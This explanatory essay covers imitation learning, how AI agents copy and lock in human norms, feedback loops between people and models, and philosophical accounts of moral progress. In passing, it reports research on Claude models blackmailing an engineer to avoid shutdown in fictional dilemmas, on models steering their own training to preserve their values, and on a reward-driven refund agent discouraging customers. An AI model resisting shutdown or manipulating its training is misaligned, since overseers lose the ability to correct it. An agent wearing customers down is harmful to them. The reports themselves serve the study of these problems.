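*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a limit on the damage. Let ε be the chance that the agent departs from the clerks' action at any one step, measured in situations the clerks reached, and let T be the number of steps. If a single step can do at most 1 unit of damage, the agent does at most T²ε more damage than the clerks over the whole task. The limit grows with the square of T because a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more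 steps for that mistake to affect. The table shows the expected number of mistakes for an agent with ε = 0.001, or one departure in a thousand steps.

| Steps in the task | If the agent recovers at once | If every step after the first mistake is wrong | The limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

When an agent cannot recover from a mistake, ten times as many steps lead to about ninety times as many mistakes. Many real tasks allow recovery. For example, an agent that opens the wrong order can often go back. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) re-examines whether the quadratic growth is inherent in the method.

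One remedy is to ask the human again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a way to do this called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The agent works through cases itself, and a clerk says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. The developer adds these answers to the original records, retrains the agent and repeats the process. The agent's shortfall relative to the clerk then grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in a case, provided that a clerk who took over after a mistake could put things right within a few steps. Sometimes nobody could, for instance after the agent has paid the wrong person. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method avoids growth with the square of T, even if it can consult the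 expert throughout.

Asking the clerks again can also bring in newer norms, because they answer by their current standards. But DAgger still trains the agent on the old records along with the new answers. Suppose 9,000 recorded cases show clerks refusing a late return from a bereaved customer, and 1,000 newer answers show them accepting one. The retrained agent gives acceptance a probability of 10%, and if it always takes the likelier action, it never accepts. To fix this, the developer has to remove the old cases or give them less weight, which requires knowing that the norm has changed.

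### Cues mistaken for reasons

An agent trained to copy human decisions can match every recorded decision and still learn the wrong rule. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots by demonstration, gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from recordings in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. It would then succeed in every training case but fail when somebody moves the bowl. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a basic problem of the method, because the recordings show what the expert could see and what the expert did, but not which of the visible things caused the action.

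The misleading cue is often the agent's own last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. For example, clerks who refuse one item in an order usually refuse the others too, so an agent trained on their decisions might learn to repeat its previous decision instead of looking at the next item.

The refund clerks might also waive the 30-day limit for customers who have been ill or bereaved. These customers usually phone, because the web form has no space for an explanation. An agent could fit the records nearly as well by waiving the limit for anyone who phones. The mistake would stay hidden until the retailer added a comment box to the form. Bereaved customers would then stop phoning and no longer get exceptions, while people who phoned for other reasons still would.

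Here the agent follows a rule that nobody ever held instead of the clerks' norm, whereas the admissions model used a proxy to reproduce a prejudice that the panel really had. The premise that a model reproduces the norms behind past decisions is false in such a case, but this is hardly reassuring, because no manager knows that the accidental rule exists and it can outlast the clerks just as a real norm can.

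Some remedies add information that ordinary recordings lack. The 2019 paper proposed letting the agent act to test which cues matter, but validated this only in simplified settings. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people looked as they acted. That would help with the bowl, but a clerk's gaze doesn't reveal what the clerk thought of a customer's story. Learning from people's comparisons of answers doesn't avoid the problem either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot experiments in which models misidentified what people valued even after many comparisons.

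### Where the recorded work comes from

Wang and colleagues complain that the makers of the most capable computer-use agents keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is recorded work. Published research gives some idea of the methods. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) and *Watch and Learn* (2025) both turn screen-recorded tutorials from the web into training data. *Watch and Learn* uses a model that infers what the person did between two successive screens. *CUA-Suite* (2026) provides about 55 hours of expert recordings, covering 10,000 tasks in 87 applications. Tutorials like these teach an agent to use software such as a spreadsheet, but they seldom cover decisions about people, such as how to treat a customer who has lost a receipt.

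In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes for training agents (Reuters, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune that the software would also take some screenshots. Meta explained that models still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus, but a recording of someone using a menu also shows which option they chose.

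More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026). Meta suspended it after an engineer found that people across the company could access the recordings, including private conversations. As of September, Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the recordings.

Other firms buy work that people have already done. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs, together with the original request. An agent can learn from the pair by treating the request as the situation and the work as the action to copy. SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, arranged nearly 100 sales of closed companies' data in a year, for $10,000 to $100,000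 each. TechSpot notes that the emails and Slack messages for sale show how teams "resolve ambiguity". People do this partly by following unwritten norms, and once a company has closed, its staff are no longer there to say whether they would still decide the same way.

The people in the recordings don't always know what the footage is for. At a textile factory in Karur, India, Shoba Kirubakaran was told to wear a camera while packing aprons. She learned that the footage was for training robots only when a reporter told her, according to NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026).

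### What the refund agent picks up

Some of the clerks' norms concern who gets an exception. They may accept a late return from a customer who writes a fluent, friendly message but hold a curt customer to the 30-day limit. The policy doesn't mention friendliness, and the clerks might deny that it matters, but the recordings include both the messages and the decisions. An agent that copies these decisions will be harder on people who write in a second language.

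The recordings also show which customers the clerks doubt. Suppose the clerks ask for photographs of the damage from 10% of customers in one district and 40% in another, and a quarter of those asked never reply. Out of 1,000 customers in each district, 25 give up in the first and 100 in the second. The retailer's software files these cases as abandoned, so an auditor who compares refusals would miss this difference. A model trained only on final decisions would not have learned to ask for photographs.

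The agent also learns from the clerks when to pass a case up. If they called a supervisor whenever a customer mentioned a lawyer, the agent will too, and people who know to make threats will reach a human while others won't. When clerks treat some kind of complaint as not worth a supervisor's time, supervisors have little reason to reconsider it, and they will have even less once no clerk is there to mention it in conversation. An agent trained on the work of caseworkers at a benefits office could copy all of these habits, in decisions that affect whether people can pay their rent.

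The retailer could correct much of this with instructions, which worked well on the travel-booking models. A manager could tell the agent to accept returns for 60 days or to ignore a customer's writing style. But the retailer recorded its clerks because nobody could write down what they did, so the manager may not know which norms need correcting.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers often follow imitation with reinforcement learning. The agent then practises in the situations its own actions lead to, so it can learn to recover from mistakes the clerks never made and find methods no clerk used.

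Reinforcement learning after imitation can change the clerks' norms, depending on the reward. If the retailer rewards closing cases quickly, the agent will probably learn to ask all customers for photographs less often, because asking takes time. If the retailer rewards low payouts, these requests help because they make customers give up, and the agent may send even more of them to those most likely to do so. A habit that doesn't affect the reward may stay roughly as the agent learned it from the clerks, because reinforcement learning puts no direct pressure on it.

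*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) offers some evidence from Anthropic's work on its Claude models about whether the effects of earlier training last. The researchers put several versions of a small model, which had received different training in Anthropic's principles, through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end. However, all of the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether a conflicting reward would have undone the earlier training.

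The study's main experiments compare copying actions with learning reasons. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant declined to misbehave in both sets of examples, so the improvement came from what it wrote about its decision.

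In a third set of examples, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem, and the assistant gave careful advice based on Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples reduced misbehaviour on the test to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. It also led to better results on a separate, broader audit. Training on examples that resembled the test was risky because it improved the test result without reducing misbehaviour on such audits, so it could hide a problem that was still there.

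Kutasov and colleagues think that when training examples don't cover a situation, a model tends to return to habits from pretraining. If they are right, a refund agent that has only copied clerks might handle an unfamiliar case however the pretraining text suggests. Their experiments used synthetic examples rather than recordings of staff, and mostly smaller models, so the percentages don't carry over to office work. Still, records of clicks contain even fewer reasons for decisions than the examples that had so little effect.

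Learning the reasons behind decisions could also make it easier for a model to notice that a norm is out of date. A model that had learned that mortgage lenders discounted wives' pay because they expected wives to stop working could check whether wives still do, while a model trained only on the decisions would have no stated reason to check. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test anything like this. If learning reasons helps good behaviour carry over to new situations, it may also help a mistaken principle carry over.

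### Copying as a form of caution

There is still a good argument for keeping an agent close to what people do. An agent set to maximise a score can cause harm that the score leaves out. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market that would do so even if it caused a crash. Similarly, a refund agent told to minimise payouts might make the form impossible to complete. An agent that copies clerks is unlikely to do that if no clerk ever did.

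That post introduced researcher Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a compromise between copying and maximising. It starts from a base distribution, such as how often clerks take each action in a given situation. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the clerks' behaviour, and picks one at random, weighted by how often the clerks chose it. Setting q to 1 gives plain imitation, and making q smaller moves the agent towards maximising.

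A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the clerks, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times theirs, even if the score leaves that harm out. If clerks make a disastrous mistake in one case in 100,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes it in at most one in 10,000.

The guarantee applies to a choice among whole courses of action. An agent that instead picked from the better half of the options at each of 20 steps could follow some sequences about a million times as often as the clerks do, because each step can double the probability. The guarantee also assumes that the base distribution is accurate. If an early mistake puts the agent in a situation no clerk has faced, it has no record of human behaviour to stay close to.

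With this kind of caution, changing a norm that ought to change can mean accepting a higher risk of unforeseen harm. In 1965 the bank's officers approved 20 of every 100 single women who applied. Suppose someone gives a quantilizer a score that correctly ranks approving these women above refusing them. With q = 0.2 it approves them all, and unforeseen harms can become at most five times as likely as they were under the officers. Had the officers approved only one such woman in 1,000, q would have to be 0.001 to get the same result, and unforeseen harms could become up to a thousand times as likely. If the officers had never approved one, the quantilizer would not approve any at any value of q.

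## How copied norms become hard to change

A refund agent trained to copy clerks' decisions will apply their norms for as long as it runs, but the retailer can switch it off at any time. Now suppose that most shops use similar agents, all of which refuse late returns from bereaved customers. Customers who trust the agents may come to see refusal as normal and stop asking for exceptions. The shops then train their next agents on records that contain few such requests. The copied norm has become dominant through the agents' widespread use, customers' trust and the feedback into training, but it is locked in only if correcting it has also become very slow or expensive.

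### Counting the same opinion twice

Qiu and colleagues combine feedback, scale and trust in a single condition. Their Lock-in Hypothesis is that the feedback loop between people and language models will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The cause is double counting. Suppose a loan officer tells a chatbot that couples with a working wife seem risky. The chatbot learns this and later tells her that such couples are risky. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it is partly her own opinion repeated. She becomes more confident, and the chatbot learns from that confidence too.

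In the formal version, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown number, such as the default rate of these couples. At every step, each person makes a new, imperfect measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate. The AI then combines everyone's estimates and sends the result back. Each estimate is weighted by its confidence. The AI multiplies each person's confidence by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's confidence by λ₂. A value of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own, and 0.1 means discounting it tenfold.

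If each person starts with one unit of confidence, the AI receives (N − 1)λ₁ units and each person gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. When this product is below 1, the returned confidence shrinks with each round trip, and new measurements lead the group to the truth. When it is above 1, the returned confidence grows with each round trip and outweighs new measurements. The group then becomes ever more certain of a value that depends mostly on its first few measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold the group has zero probability of settling on the truth.

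With 101 agents (100 people and the AI), trust of 0.1 in each direction gives a product of exactly 1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1), so any higher trust makes confidence grow. At 0.11 the product is 1.21, and ten round trips multiply the original confidence almost sevenfold. None of these people is gullible, since each discounts the AI's confidence about ninefold.

The threshold is low because there are so many people. With one person and one AI, λ₁λ₂ alone must exceed 1, so at least one of them must trust the other more than itself. Even with a billion users, though, lock-in isn't certain. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of five million may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. A developer could also limit the total weight of user opinion. If the AI gave all its users combined the weight of one person, lock-in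 would again require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

The model also assumes that the question has a true answer. A question about default rates has one, but philosophers dispute whether questions like "Should a lender count a wife's full pay?" do. If such questions have no true answer, a group can't converge on a false one. The group's confidence would still grow, because that growth doesn't depend on whether the opinion is true. People could become very sure of a norm that few of them had examined independently, with the earliest opinions counting most.

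### A simulated population and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The simulated people started with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, a second copy of the model read all their opinions, combined them into one statement and sent it to everyone as an expert's view. The people revised their opinions according to a preset level of trust.

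On all four topics, opinions ended close together near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg began in two camps, with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were near 0.9. An expert who only averaged opinions would have left the group near 0.5, so the way the language model summarised or revised opinions must have moved them higher. The simulated people received no new evidence, and a single model produced both their opinions and the expert's. The simulation shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but it doesn't show that real people would behave this way.

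Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, which Bhatia and colleagues had used as training data. It contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. The researchers extracted the ideas in users' messages, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how diverse these were. If the hypothesis is right, this diversity should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one.

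The results were mixed. Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data, although other measures of diversity gave unclear or opposite results for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, the effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

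The diversity measure also captures the topics people write about more than their opinions on them. A user who argues for abortion and one who argues against it raise the same topic, so they add little measured diversity even though they disagree. And a loss of diversity doesn't show that the remaining ideas are old.

### People who learn from a biased system

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested parts of the loop in experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

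The network had amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced the same bias. When they added that bias to random answers, the network answered "more sad" every time. The bank's model similarly approved all applicants where the past approval rate was 60% and none where it was 20%.

A new group of 50 people then worked with the network that had learned from human answers. Beforehand, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. The answers they gave before seeing the network's were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61% in the last block of trials, so they had learned the bias rather than just copying individual answers.

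When people replaced the network, the final group showed no significant shift (50.6% before the interaction and 51.5% during it). Trust seems to explain part of the difference. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers presented the network as a person, participants changed their answer in 17% of disagreements and picked up less of the bias.

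Another experiment tested something closer to a social norm. When asked for a photo of a financial manager, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced a white man 85% of the time. Participants chose the most likely financial manager from six faces, each a different combination of race and sex. After they looked at the generated images, the share choosing the white man rose from 32% to 38%. It didn't rise in a control group that looked at abstract patterns.

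Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once. They didn't train a second network on the more biased answers, so nobody knows whether the bias would have kept growing. They also didn't test how long the effect lasts. The loop can also spread accuracy. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants learned as much from a biased algorithm as from the accurate one, but believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

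### Assistants that remember who their users were

A personal assistant that learns one user's values can slow down changes in those values, even if no other user affects it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, analyse this case in a mathematical model from Google DeepMind. It has three moving parts: the user's values, the assistant's stored picture of them, and the environment, meaning the values that currently work best in the user's society. At each step:

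- the stored picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's present values (this λ is unrelated to λ₁ and λ₂)
- the user moves a fraction w of the way towards the environment, by learning from experience
- the user also moves a fraction α of the way towards the stored picture, because the assistant is influential.

In effect, α measures AI influence, though Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength". A high α does not mean that the assistant understands its user well.

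If the environment changes at a steady speed, the user ends up trailing it by a fixed (α + λ)/(λ · w) steps of environmental change.

The paper's default values, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, show where this comes from. The user has to move one unit per step to keep up. Learning closes 5% of the distance at each step, so without AI influence the user keeps up at a distance of 20. The assistant's picture is 1/λ = 10 units behind the user. With α = 0.1, the assistant pulls the user back by one unit per step. Learning then has to move the user two units forward instead of one, which requires a distance of 40. With α = 0.5, the pull is five units and the distance grows to 120.

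The table also shows the effect of a faster assistant. The last column, which follows from the same equations, gives the time the user eventually needs to halve the remaining distance after a sudden, rather than steady, change in the environment.

| AI influence (α) | Assistant's update rate (λ) | Lag behind steady change, in steps | Steps to halve the distance after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
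| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 89 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 17 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 removes most of the extra lag at α = 0.1, because the assistant's picture is then only two units out of date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest varying both α and λ as conditions change, but warn that very fast updates could make values oscillate.

Users may not notice the lag. In the model, they use an assistant less when its picture of them is wrong, but at λ = 0.1 that picture is always 10 units behind the user, whether the user is 20 or 120 units behind the environment. At the default settings, users would still use the assistant for 99.8% of tasks. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because the assistant seems accurate to a user who is out of date in nearly the same way. Flattery can make the trap harder to escape by hiding even this small mismatch. According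 to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and others found that flattering answers are common among leading chatbots and increase users' trust and dependence.

Two extensions of the model make the lag worse. In the first, users learn about the environment partly through the assistant's picture of it. If half of what they learn comes this way, the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 40 steps to 90. In the second, institutions follow public opinion, so users who change slowly also slow down the environment. If institutions respond as fast as users learn, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, even without AI influence. It changes at a third of that speed with α = 0.1 and a seventh with α = 0.5.

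In the basic model, though, this is only a delay. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effects of a sudden change always die out eventually, no matter how strong the AI influence is. Their simulation of a large shock stopped 120 steps after the shock. At α = 0.5 and the default settings, the distance halves only every 89 steps, so the strongly influenced population they describe as trapped would not have had time to recover.

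The delay can become permanent if the assistant also holds to a fixed set of values chosen by its developer. Suppose α = 0.1 and w = 0.05 as before, and the assistant's picture moves towards the developer's values as strongly as towards the user's. If the environment then stops changing, the user ends up halfway between the environment and the developer's values, and stays there until somebody revises those values. This is the most worrying version of the model for copied norms, because values learned from old records and never revised would have the same effect.

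Tomašev and colleagues chose the settings, so none of these numbers come from measurements of people. A step could be a day or a year. The formula shows which changes would increase or reduce the lag, but not whether today's assistants cause a lag that matters.

### Does the environment set the right values?

Tomašev and colleagues measure a user's success by how closely the user's values fit the environment. A loan officer in 1965 might have thought that single women should get mortgages while working at a bank that reprimanded officers for approving them. The values that worked best at that bank included prejudice against single women. Under the model, this officer would be badly adapted, and an assistant that made the officer more conventional would be helpful.

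The formula also applies when norms get worse. If a society gradually came to accept imprisonment without trial, strongly influenced users would be 120 steps behind that change too, and most of us would welcome the delay. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this. They make no claims about what people should value, and they say that the model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change and that an attachment to past values might protect people from an erosion of human rights.

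The result that more AI influence always means lower utility therefore depends on assuming that the environment is right. Without that assumption, the model shows only that influential assistants with outdated pictures of their users slow changes in values. That is bad only if the changes would have been improvements.

### What can loosen a copied norm

Developers replace their chatbot models often, but this may not prevent lock-in. OpenAI writes its specification of how its models should behave for models at most three months ahead. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that new models may still inherit much of their predecessors' behaviour. Developers train them partly on text from older models, which can pass on more than skills. In experiments that the essay cites, a student model picked up its teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of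 the teacher acting on them.

People also make models harder to change. A company needs agreement from many teams to rewrite a model's specification, and it knows less about how a new version will fail than about how the old one does. Businesses build software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. Users get attached to familiar behaviour, which made it hard for OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o. Some of this inertia is useful. If the public expects chatbots to be politically impartial, it is harder for a company or government to introduce a partisan one unnoticed.

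The essay predicts that developers can still change specific, easily noticed behaviour, such as a rule about which returns to accept, by training on examples of the opposite. Broad attitudes could take much longer to change, and a general suspicion of customers who complain might survive several replacements of the model. Replacing a model also doesn't guarantee newer norms, since successive versions of Claude Sonnet didn't become steadily more critical of animal use. Some systems are also rarely replaced, such as the bail score that New York used for seventeen years.

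Retraining could become less reliable if models learn to influence it. There are early reports of models reasoning about how training would change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes such reasoning in GLM-5.3, apparently in defence of goals its developers wanted. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5.2 trying to steer its training to preserve its values.

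Competition between models helps only if their norms differ. Kirgis found that models from most developers departed further from Americans' moral ratings as they became more capable, so having several suppliers doesn't guarantee much variety. Models could also grow more alike by learning from one another's output. Tomašev and colleagues simulated two users who never met but whose assistants exchanged data. When the assistants learned much more strongly from each other than from the users, they became similar to each other but remained poorly matched to both users.

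People also learn for themselves. In the DeepMind model, doubling w halves the lag at any level of AI influence. Glickman and Sharot's first group answered "more sad" 57% of the time in the first block but 52% afterwards, so practice had removed much of the bias before any AI was involved. Qiu and colleagues add that people check facts, and that language models have some sources of ability that don't depend on human opinion. AI can also help people revise their beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

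But people can learn from experience only if they can see their mistakes, and selective labels prevent lenders and judges from seeing when they have been too strict. If a model copies an overly strict rule and every lender or court uses the model, there may be no exceptions left to learn from. In the DeepMind model, w is then close to zero for that norm, and even a small AI influence can make the lag very long.

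## Moral progress and whether a copy can take part in it

The case against lock-in assumes that later norms can be better than earlier ones, but philosophers disagree about what moral progress is and whether it happens.

### What would count as an improvement

Moral progress is a change in moral beliefs or practices that improves them. Musschenga and Meynen (2021), in *Moral Progress*, also require a causal link between the earlier state and the better one. An architect who improves a design by altering it at random has been lucky but has not made progress. Similarly, if the bank lost its 1965 model in a fire and bought another that happened to treat women fairly, it would not have made moral progress.

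*Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) distinguishes changes in people's moral attitudes ("narrow" progress) from morally important changes that may not depend on attitudes, such as a fall in child mortality ("wide" progress). Lock-in mainly threatens narrow progress, because an AI system whose norms stayed the same could still reduce child mortality by helping develop a vaccine.

Peter Singer describes moral progress as an expanding circle in which people who once cared only about their family or tribe came to care about strangers and, increasingly, animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, Singer credits reasoning with this change, because people who set aside their own desires and customs can see that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* objects that this picture merges the question of which beings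 count with the question of how much weight their interests get. The language models that nearly always saved one human over 100 dogs might have counted dogs' interests, but they gave those interests very little weight.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher regards morality as a tool that people developed for living together. It deals with "altruism failures", in which members of a group ignore one another's interests. Kitcher (2012) uses John Stuart Mill's phrase "experiments of living" for the ways societies have tried to solve such problems over tens of thousands of years. On this view, norms improve when they solve these problems better, and moral progress has no end point because new problems keep appearing. Kitcher identifies problems by asking whether anyone resents a situation, and solutions by asking what everyone affected would accept if they were fully informed and sympathetic to one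 another. A wife whose lender ignored half her salary had good reason for resentment, but the lender's files would contain no record of it for a model to learn from.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's biocultural theory explains morality through both evolution and culture. Some conservatives argue that evolution hard-wired people to favour their own group, so concern for outsiders can't grow much further. Buchanan and Powell reply that this tendency is flexible, and that people can become more inclusive when they are safe and reasonably well off. *Butchering Benevolence* argues that even this reply concedes too much to the conservatives.

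Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, also reject any single measure of progress. The types of progress they list include better moral reasoning, better compliance with valid norms, and "proper demoralization", which means no longer condemning things that were never wrong. They distrust theories that specify in advance what progress consists of, because people make mistakes about morality.

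These accounts imply different drawbacks to freezing a system's norms. If Singer is right, a system that had learned equal consideration could keep that principle forever, although it would still need new facts, such as which animals feel pain. If Kitcher is right, even a system with excellent norms would become less suitable as new problems arose. Buchanan and Powell's view gives a reason to doubt that anyone can tell when norms are good enough to freeze.

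### What realists, constructivists and relativists can object to

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Huemer's historical argument for this view. Torture, slavery, war and capital punishment have all declined sharply, and Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are true. For a realist, then, lock-in can stop people from discovering moral truths.

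Thomas Nagel, also a realist, thinks some of these truths become accessible only at certain times. In his view, good reasoning could have shown people in any period that slavery was wrong, but people in feudal societies could not have grasped the modern case for freedom of religion, because they lacked the necessary ideas about the individual and the state. If Nagel is right, an AI system restricted to feudal concepts couldn't have worked out that case however well it reasoned.

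Constructivists hold that norms are valid if people would agree to them under suitable conditions. Kitcher is a pragmatist, but his imagined conversation among everyone affected is similar. A constructivist can object to lock-in because, even if everyone alive in 2026 accepted a norm, people born later would have to live under it without having had a say.

Relativists believe that right and wrong depend on a culture's values. Jesse Prinz therefore calls a change from one set of values to another "moral conversion", which seems like an improvement afterwards only because people judge it by their new values. On this view, the bank's 1965 norms were different from ours but not objectively worse. Prinz does allow for improvement by non-moral standards such as well-being, consistency and stability. A relativist could appeal to well-being to oppose a norm that makes people miserable, but stability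 is a reason to keep norms as they are. Relativists can also object on behalf of people who now reject an old norm, but not if a system has persuaded everyone to accept it.

### Williams on unrecognised catastrophes

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is probably doing something terrible without realising it. By a moral catastrophe, Williams means wrongdoing that is serious (closer to killing or enslaving people than to insulting them), happens on a large scale and involves many members of society. The argument assumes moral realism, and its first version is an induction:

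1. Most past societies committed moral catastrophes without knowing it.
2. We are in much the same position as they were.
3. So we are probably committing one too.

As evidence for the first premise, Williams points to crusaders, colonisers and slave-owners, many of whom seem to have sincerely believed in what they were doing. Williams admits that this is largely a personal impression, not a historian's finding. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people.

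Relativists would reject this premise, as would people who prefer the moral views of the past. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) finds both replies implausible in view of slavery and genocide. A more awkward objection is that we use present values to identify past catastrophes, and then conclude that present values are unreliable. But we could be right about slavery and still be badly wrong about something else.

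One could challenge the second premise by arguing that we have finally reached the right values. Williams thinks this would be a remarkable coincidence. The first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but Williams's parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. A more modest reply is that free speech and knowledge of earlier mistakes help modern societies find errors sooner. That lowers the probability of a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that we have found every error.

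Williams's second argument relies on the number of moral questions we could be wrong about, not on history. These include animals, abortion, prisons, global poverty and what we owe to future generations. Suppose there are 15 such questions, and we are 95% sure about each one that our practice is not catastrophic. If the questions are independent, the probability that none of these practices is catastrophic is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%, so it is more likely than not that at least one is.

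The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Raising confidence in each practice from 95% to 99% lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 54% to 14%. If confidence stayed at 95% but all 15 answers depended on a single moral theory, and so were right or wrong together, the chance would be 5%. Williams expects the true figure to be higher than 54%, because a full list would be longer and many possible errors exclude one another. For example, we can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. With 15 mutually exclusive errors at 5% each, the chance would be 75%. These numbers aren't measurements, but a figure near zero would require near certainty about every item on a long list.

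If Williams is right, a model that accurately copies present decisions probably helps carry out some catastrophe, and its developers don't know which norm to remove. Guarding against each possible error separately won't work, because people can often err in either direction and precautions compete for money. Williams instead recommends preparing for any of these errors by investing in moral and scientific inquiry and keeping institutions flexible.

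Williams gives the Corwin Amendment to the US Constitution, which Congress passed in 1861 but too few states ratified, as an example of what to avoid. It would have prevented the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Williams prefers laws with sunset clauses, which expire unless people who have lived under them renew them. By contrast, a model keeps applying copied norms until somebody intervenes.

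### Norms worth protecting

Flexible institutions also make it easier for norms to get worse. Philosophical Disquisitions argues against Williams that moral revolutionaries have often led societies into disaster, and that constitutions entrench some values partly to prevent this. Most philosophers who now defend the idea of moral progress accept that it can reverse. If Buchanan and Powell are right that inclusive attitudes depend on safety and prosperity, a war or a depression could undo those attitudes.

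The abolition of slavery is an obvious candidate for protection. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, but the Corwin Amendment, which would have been the Thirteenth had it been ratified, would have protected slavery. Both were attempts to put a norm beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, and one is admirable and the other appalling because of the norm each chose. But the Corwin Amendment would also have prevented its own repeal, whereas the 1865 amendment left the usual procedure for changing the Constitution in place. A society that is confident but not certain about a norm can protect it as the 1865 amendment did, by making it hard but not impossible to change.

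In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), the law professor Rebecca Crootof compares deliberate entrenchment to Odysseus choosing to be tied to the mast. But she also asks who decides what to entrench, since private companies with their own interests often design the systems.

Imitation can preserve a norm without anyone deciding to preserve it. Legislators who entrench abolition pick out one norm, debate it and write it down. A model trained on a bank's files keeps both the loan officers' refusal to take bribes and their refusal to lend to single women, without anyone having considered either. Writing a valuable norm down as a rule therefore protects it better than hoping a model has picked it up from old decisions.

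### Is there a safe choice of values?

Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that developers can't solve the problem by choosing better values for "moral machines", systems that use representations of human values to make decisions or give advice. A machine that encodes the current consensus will entrench it, but people may reject one that encodes more progressive values, which could also slow progress.

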